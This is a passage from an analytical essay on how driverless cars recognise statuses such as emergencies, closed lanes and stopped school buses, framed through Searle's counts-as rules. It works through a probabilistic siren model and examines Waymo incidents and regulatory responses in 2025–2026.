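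The car starts with a 12.5% probability of an emergency, or odds of 1 to 7. A siren cue is seven times as likely in an emergency as otherwise (0.875 divided by 0.125), so one cue raises the odds to 7 to 7, a 50% probability. A second cue raises the odds to 49 to 7, or 87.5%, if it is independent and the situation has not changed.

These results depend heavily on the starting figure. The right-hand column assumes that there is an emergency in only 1 of every 1,000 moments.

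| Siren cues | Starting at 12.5% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 70.6% |

The model treats the sound at each step as independent evidence, but in a real car, one car alarm might cause four detections in a row.

The researchers also set the preferences by hand to illustrate the idea. These preferences determine how much evidence the car needs before it crosses a solid line. In a simplified version with invented numbers, being in the right lane is worth 9 in an emergency and 1 otherwise, and honking subtracts 4. If the probability of an emergency is p, crossing is worth 9p + (1 − p) − 4, or 8p − 3. The car crosses when p is above 37.5%, so one cue is enough. If honking subtracts 6, the threshold is 62.5% and the car needs two cues.

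In this model, the car avoids crossing the solid line only because crossing leads to honking. A version that learned its expectations on empty roads, where nobody honks, might cross the line freely. Guala and Hindriks's penalty has the same weakness. The rulebook and the written exception both avoid this weakness because each contains a rule about the line itself.

The simulation shows that preferences tied to a hidden state can produce the right choices in a tiny task with four locations and two possible actions. The simulated world has no traffic in the right lane that the car could hit, and no ambulance whose position matters. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design the model for each task and that it does not learn from experience, though they say other versions could learn their settings. They propose it as a module for a larger system. In California, such a module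 would at least need a check that leaving the lane is reasonably safe.

### Is the hidden "context" a context?

The researchers use "context" differently from Searle, whose C is a setting, such as a public road in California, that does not by itself require anyone to move over. In the simulation, "emergency" functions as a status that the car infers from the siren and that then changes what the car should do. "Stay" and "cross" are even closer to Searle's deontic powers, since they represent what the line forbids or permits.

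*ScenicRules* uses "context" in the same way when it lists an emergency vehicle on duty among its driving contexts. Being on duty is a status of the vehicle, and a program should derive it from facts before reordering the rules.

In the simulation's model, the siren is evidence of an emergency that exists independently of it, as smoke is evidence of fire, so "emergency" is not quite a status there either. In German law, the horn and blue light together help create the duty to clear the way. A better model would have separate variables for whether the call is urgent, whether the signals are on, and whether the ambulance has right of way, with a counts-as rule connecting the signals to the right of way. If the crew were driving home with the lights and siren on, the first variable would be false and the other two true. Under the simulation's model, the car would have less reason to move over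 as it learned more about the crew's journey, but under the better model it would still make way.

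## What do recent failures of driverless cars show?

Recent failures have several causes, and explicit counts-as rules would have addressed only some of them. They would most likely have helped with a fault that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses because the software put a minor duty ahead of a major one. They would not have helped a car that got a wrong answer from a remote worker. For several other incidents, the public record does not show what went wrong inside the car.

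### A letter to the industry

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called the inability to deal with emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the term "edge case", which engineers use for a rare situation at the limits of what a system can handle.

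In safety engineering, a functional insufficiency is a gap in a system's specification or performance, rather than a broken part. A car with no rule for emergency scenes has a gap in its specification, while a car that has the rule but misses the flares has a gap in its performance. The letter's list covers both kinds of gap, because flares and cones are objects a camera can detect, while "active emergency scene" is a status. A car could detect every cone and still not infer that it has to stay out.

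The letter doesn't give the number of incidents or the mileage, so readers can't calculate an incident rate from it. It also doesn't name any companies. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment. NHTSA planned to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, but no developer appears to have published an answer.

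The agency is also working on new rules. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said that NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them, and to finish the requirements before President Trump's current term ends. NHTSA is drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. A company could presumably pass tests of behaviour with or without explicit rules in its software. But officials will have to define what counts as an emergency scene before they can test whether a car stays out of one.

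### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

The Reuters story mentions videos that reportedly show Waymo cars blocking an ambulance and driving through an active police scene. It also cites local reports that a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in late May 2026. It includes no explanation from Waymo for any of these incidents. In June, EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that new state regulations would require licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis had blocked first responders.

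A human driver would have recognised that the ambulance and the fire trucks had right of way, assuming they were using their lights and sirens. It is hard to tell from a video why a car failed to make way, since a stationary car looks much the same whatever the reason. The table shows what the car's log might contain if it stored statuses explicitly.

| What the log contains | Step that failed |
|---|---|
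| A large vehicle behind, but no lamp or siren | Sensing X |
| A lamp and a siren, but no emergency vehicle | Knowing the rule |
| An emergency vehicle, wrongly recorded as parked at a scene | Identifying the context |
| A duty to make way, wrongly defeated by another duty | Settling a conflict |
| A decision to pull over, but no movement | Carrying out the manoeuvre |

A better counts-as rule could correct the second failure and perhaps the third. The fourth needs a ranking or an exception. The first needs better sensors or detectors, and the last might need a different planner or more room on the street.

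### Driving between the cones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles.

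A human driver would have recognised a closed lane or ramp. A row of cones, like the line of stones in Searle's parable, works only if drivers accept it as a boundary. A planner that treats each cone only as an obstacle will search for a gap wide enough to drive through.

Waymo says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a failure to settle a conflict, and the second a failure to recognise a status. The recall report does not specify which cars made which mistake. According to the report, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. They may have failed to detect the signs, or detected them but failed to interpret them.

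Waymo's remedy included new software that recognized construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. The company also improved its advance information about planned closures, which gives the car a second way to identify closed lanes, and made more remote help available. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

Even after the remedy, three Waymo cars still entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company has not said publicly whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and drove on.

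These 16 entries happened on only four days. Cars that run the same software may repeat the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes. There may be fewer than 16 separate faults, but a road worker who sees one robotaxi drive in should expect that another could follow. The entries can't be turned into a rate, because Waymo's reported figure of over half a million trips a week doesn't show how many trips used a freeway or passed a closure.

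### A traffic break on Interstate 280

The day after the Burlingame incident, a driverless Waymo approached a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280, near John Daly Boulevard. In a traffic break, police hold vehicles behind patrol cars while a hazard is cleared, in this case debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, then hesitated. Several officers moved their vehicles to block it, one swerving into the gap, and the Waymo returned to the queue. A video described by Maxwell (2026) in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* shows the car using its turn signal at one point.

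A human driver would have recognised an order to stay behind the patrol cars. The police gave this order by how they positioned their vehicles, without needing a sign or gesture. In Searle's form, the rule might be "patrol cars holding back all lanes count as a police order not to pass, on a freeway".

The car's hesitation suggests that it detected the patrol cars, but doesn't show how it classified them. If it treated them as ordinary slow vehicles, it either lacked this rule or failed to recognise the context. It might instead have treated them as parked emergency vehicles and followed the move-over law by changing lanes to pass them, when the police wanted it to stay behind. Either mistake could produce the manoeuvre in the video.

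Writing the rule would be easier than detecting its X. The program would have to work out from the movements of several vehicles that the police were blocking the road together. It also had no other source of information, since the Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Potter found no report of a citation. A Waymo spokesperson called the recent episodes "largely isolated incidents", which does not identify the step that failed.

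On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. The department also cited the traffic break. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can both detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

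Waymo paused its freeway service in other states too, and said that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That claim and the department's finding could both be correct, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anybody doesn't add to the crash figures, even though workers there were relying on drivers to stay out.

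### Stopped school buses

In every US state, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median, according to Education Week (2026). The bus's flashing red lights and extended stop arm count as a signal to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus displaying both and passed close to students who were getting off, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In a 24 November email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) cited a letter from Austin's school district that listed 19 incidents there. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were being picked up and dropped off.

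Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives an unusually clear account of a conflict between statuses. The company designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", a term it also uses for public buses and school buses. The fault worked as follows:

1. The car stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
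2. The software inferred that the car might be holding up the bus, or another priority vehicle.
3. The car drove on to get out of the way.

The software had therefore recognised the school bus and begun to respond correctly. It then failed to resolve a conflict with its duty not to hold up buses. Usually there was no real conflict, because a bus that is letting children on or off isn't trying to leave. Waymo traced the change to a release dated 20 August 2025, which altered how its software predicted what other road users would do. The duty not to hold up buses had been in the system before then without causing this problem.

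An engineer could repair the fault with either of two rules:

- **An exception to the status:** A school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out does not count as held up by a car that has stopped for it.
- **A ranking of the duties:** The duty to stay stopped for a school bus defeats the duty not to hold up a priority vehicle.

Waymo's remedy resembles the ranking. It works even when the prediction is wrong, but if a real ambulance is stuck behind a car that has stopped for a school bus, the ranking would keep the car where it is. The car might still be able to make way by pulling over without passing the bus. Waymo does not say whether its software contains the ranking as a written rule or has learned it.

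The company finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. A Waymo passed another Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. The agency said most of the incidents came after the update, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). The ranking may have been incomplete, or the later incidents may have had other causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's total is hidden, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

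Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, about 42 million times a year by a survey-based estimate in Education Week. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But there are far more human drivers than robotaxis, so these totals don't show which is safer.

Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations for illegally passing stopped school buses between 25 September and 14 November 2025. School Transportation News puts the fleet's driving at 2 million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Citations are a poor measure, though, because the Austin school district alone had documented 19 incidents by late November. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, Waymo said its updates had made its cars better than human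 drivers around school buses. Confirming that would require dividing the number of illegal passes by the number of stopped buses encountered, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

### Wrong answers and late answers

One incident after the update had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo on East Oltorf Street in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, the car then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

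The question was partly about a brute fact, whether the signals were on, and a person answered it incorrectly. Given that answer, even a perfect counts-as rule would have led to the same mistake. The failure was therefore in sensing X, although a human made the error rather than a camera.

Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles. Their drivers may have recognised the signal and ignored it, or failed to notice it. Four of those five vehicles passed before the Waymo moved, so copying other traffic would not have helped the car either.

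The car could have treated the remote worker's answer as evidence instead of a final ruling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its cameras indicated a 95% chance that the signals were on, and that a remote worker gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. The odds that the signals are on start at 19 to 1. A "No" is 49 times as likely when they are off as when they are on, so the odds fall to 19 to 49, or a 28% chance. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait whenever that chance is above about 1%. With these numbers, it should have stayed where it was and asked again. The preliminary report does not give the real car's estimate of that chance.

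During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stalled at junctions. A human driver would have known to stop and take turns with other traffic. Waymo said that it designs its cars to do the same by treating dark signals as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But some cars asked a remote worker for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

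The cars that requested help had the rule but could not determine with enough certainty that it applied. The uncertainty was about X, whether the signal was dead, because a camera may also detect no light when a working signal is not properly visible. The cars then failed to move because too few people were available to answer their requests.

A shared record could have reduced the number of questions. Once a worker has confirmed that several neighbouring signals are dark, a power cut is the most likely explanation for the next dark one. The company could then record a power cut for the whole district and send that record to every car there, so that each car needs less evidence from its own cameras. The cars would still have to take turns with human drivers, some of whom might not know the rule or might not stop.

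### What written rules could have prevented

| Incident | Status to recognise | Step that failed | Would an explicit rule have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked ambulance and fire trucks | Right of way | Not public | Unknown |
| Ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Closed ramp | Sensing the sign or knowing its meaning | Only if the cars detected the sign |
| Cones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Closed lane | Settling a conflict, recognising the zone, or both | Partly |
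| Route 101, November 2026 | Closed road | Not public | Unknown |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Police order not to pass | Probably knowing the rule or identifying the context | Perhaps, if the car could detect the manoeuvre |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Signal to stop and wait | Settling a conflict | Probably |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Signal to stop and wait | Sensing X, by a remote worker | No |
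| Dark traffic lights, December 2025 | Junction where everyone must stop | Confirming X in time | No, as the cars had the rule |

The table cannot show how often each step fails in general. These incidents became public because somebody filmed them, issued a citation or opened an investigation. A car that keeps waiting after an ambulance has turned off is unlikely to attract the same attention.

For the school bus failures, an explicit rule might have been most useful before the cars reached the road. The August release changed how the software made predictions, and an engineer reviewing that change might not have thought of school buses. A rule for checking finished drives could say that a car that has stopped for a school bus must not pass it while the stop arm is out. If Waymo had checked enough simulated encounters against this rule, it could have found the fault without knowing the cause.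 Waymo may have had a similar test, but if so, the test did not stop the release.

After deployment, the same test could check recordings from the road, but it would miss a violation if the car had failed to detect the bus's stop arm, because the car's log would contain no stop signal. The bus in Austin had its own cameras, which recorded the vehicles that passed it. Comparing recordings like these with the car's log would reveal both the violation and the missed signal.
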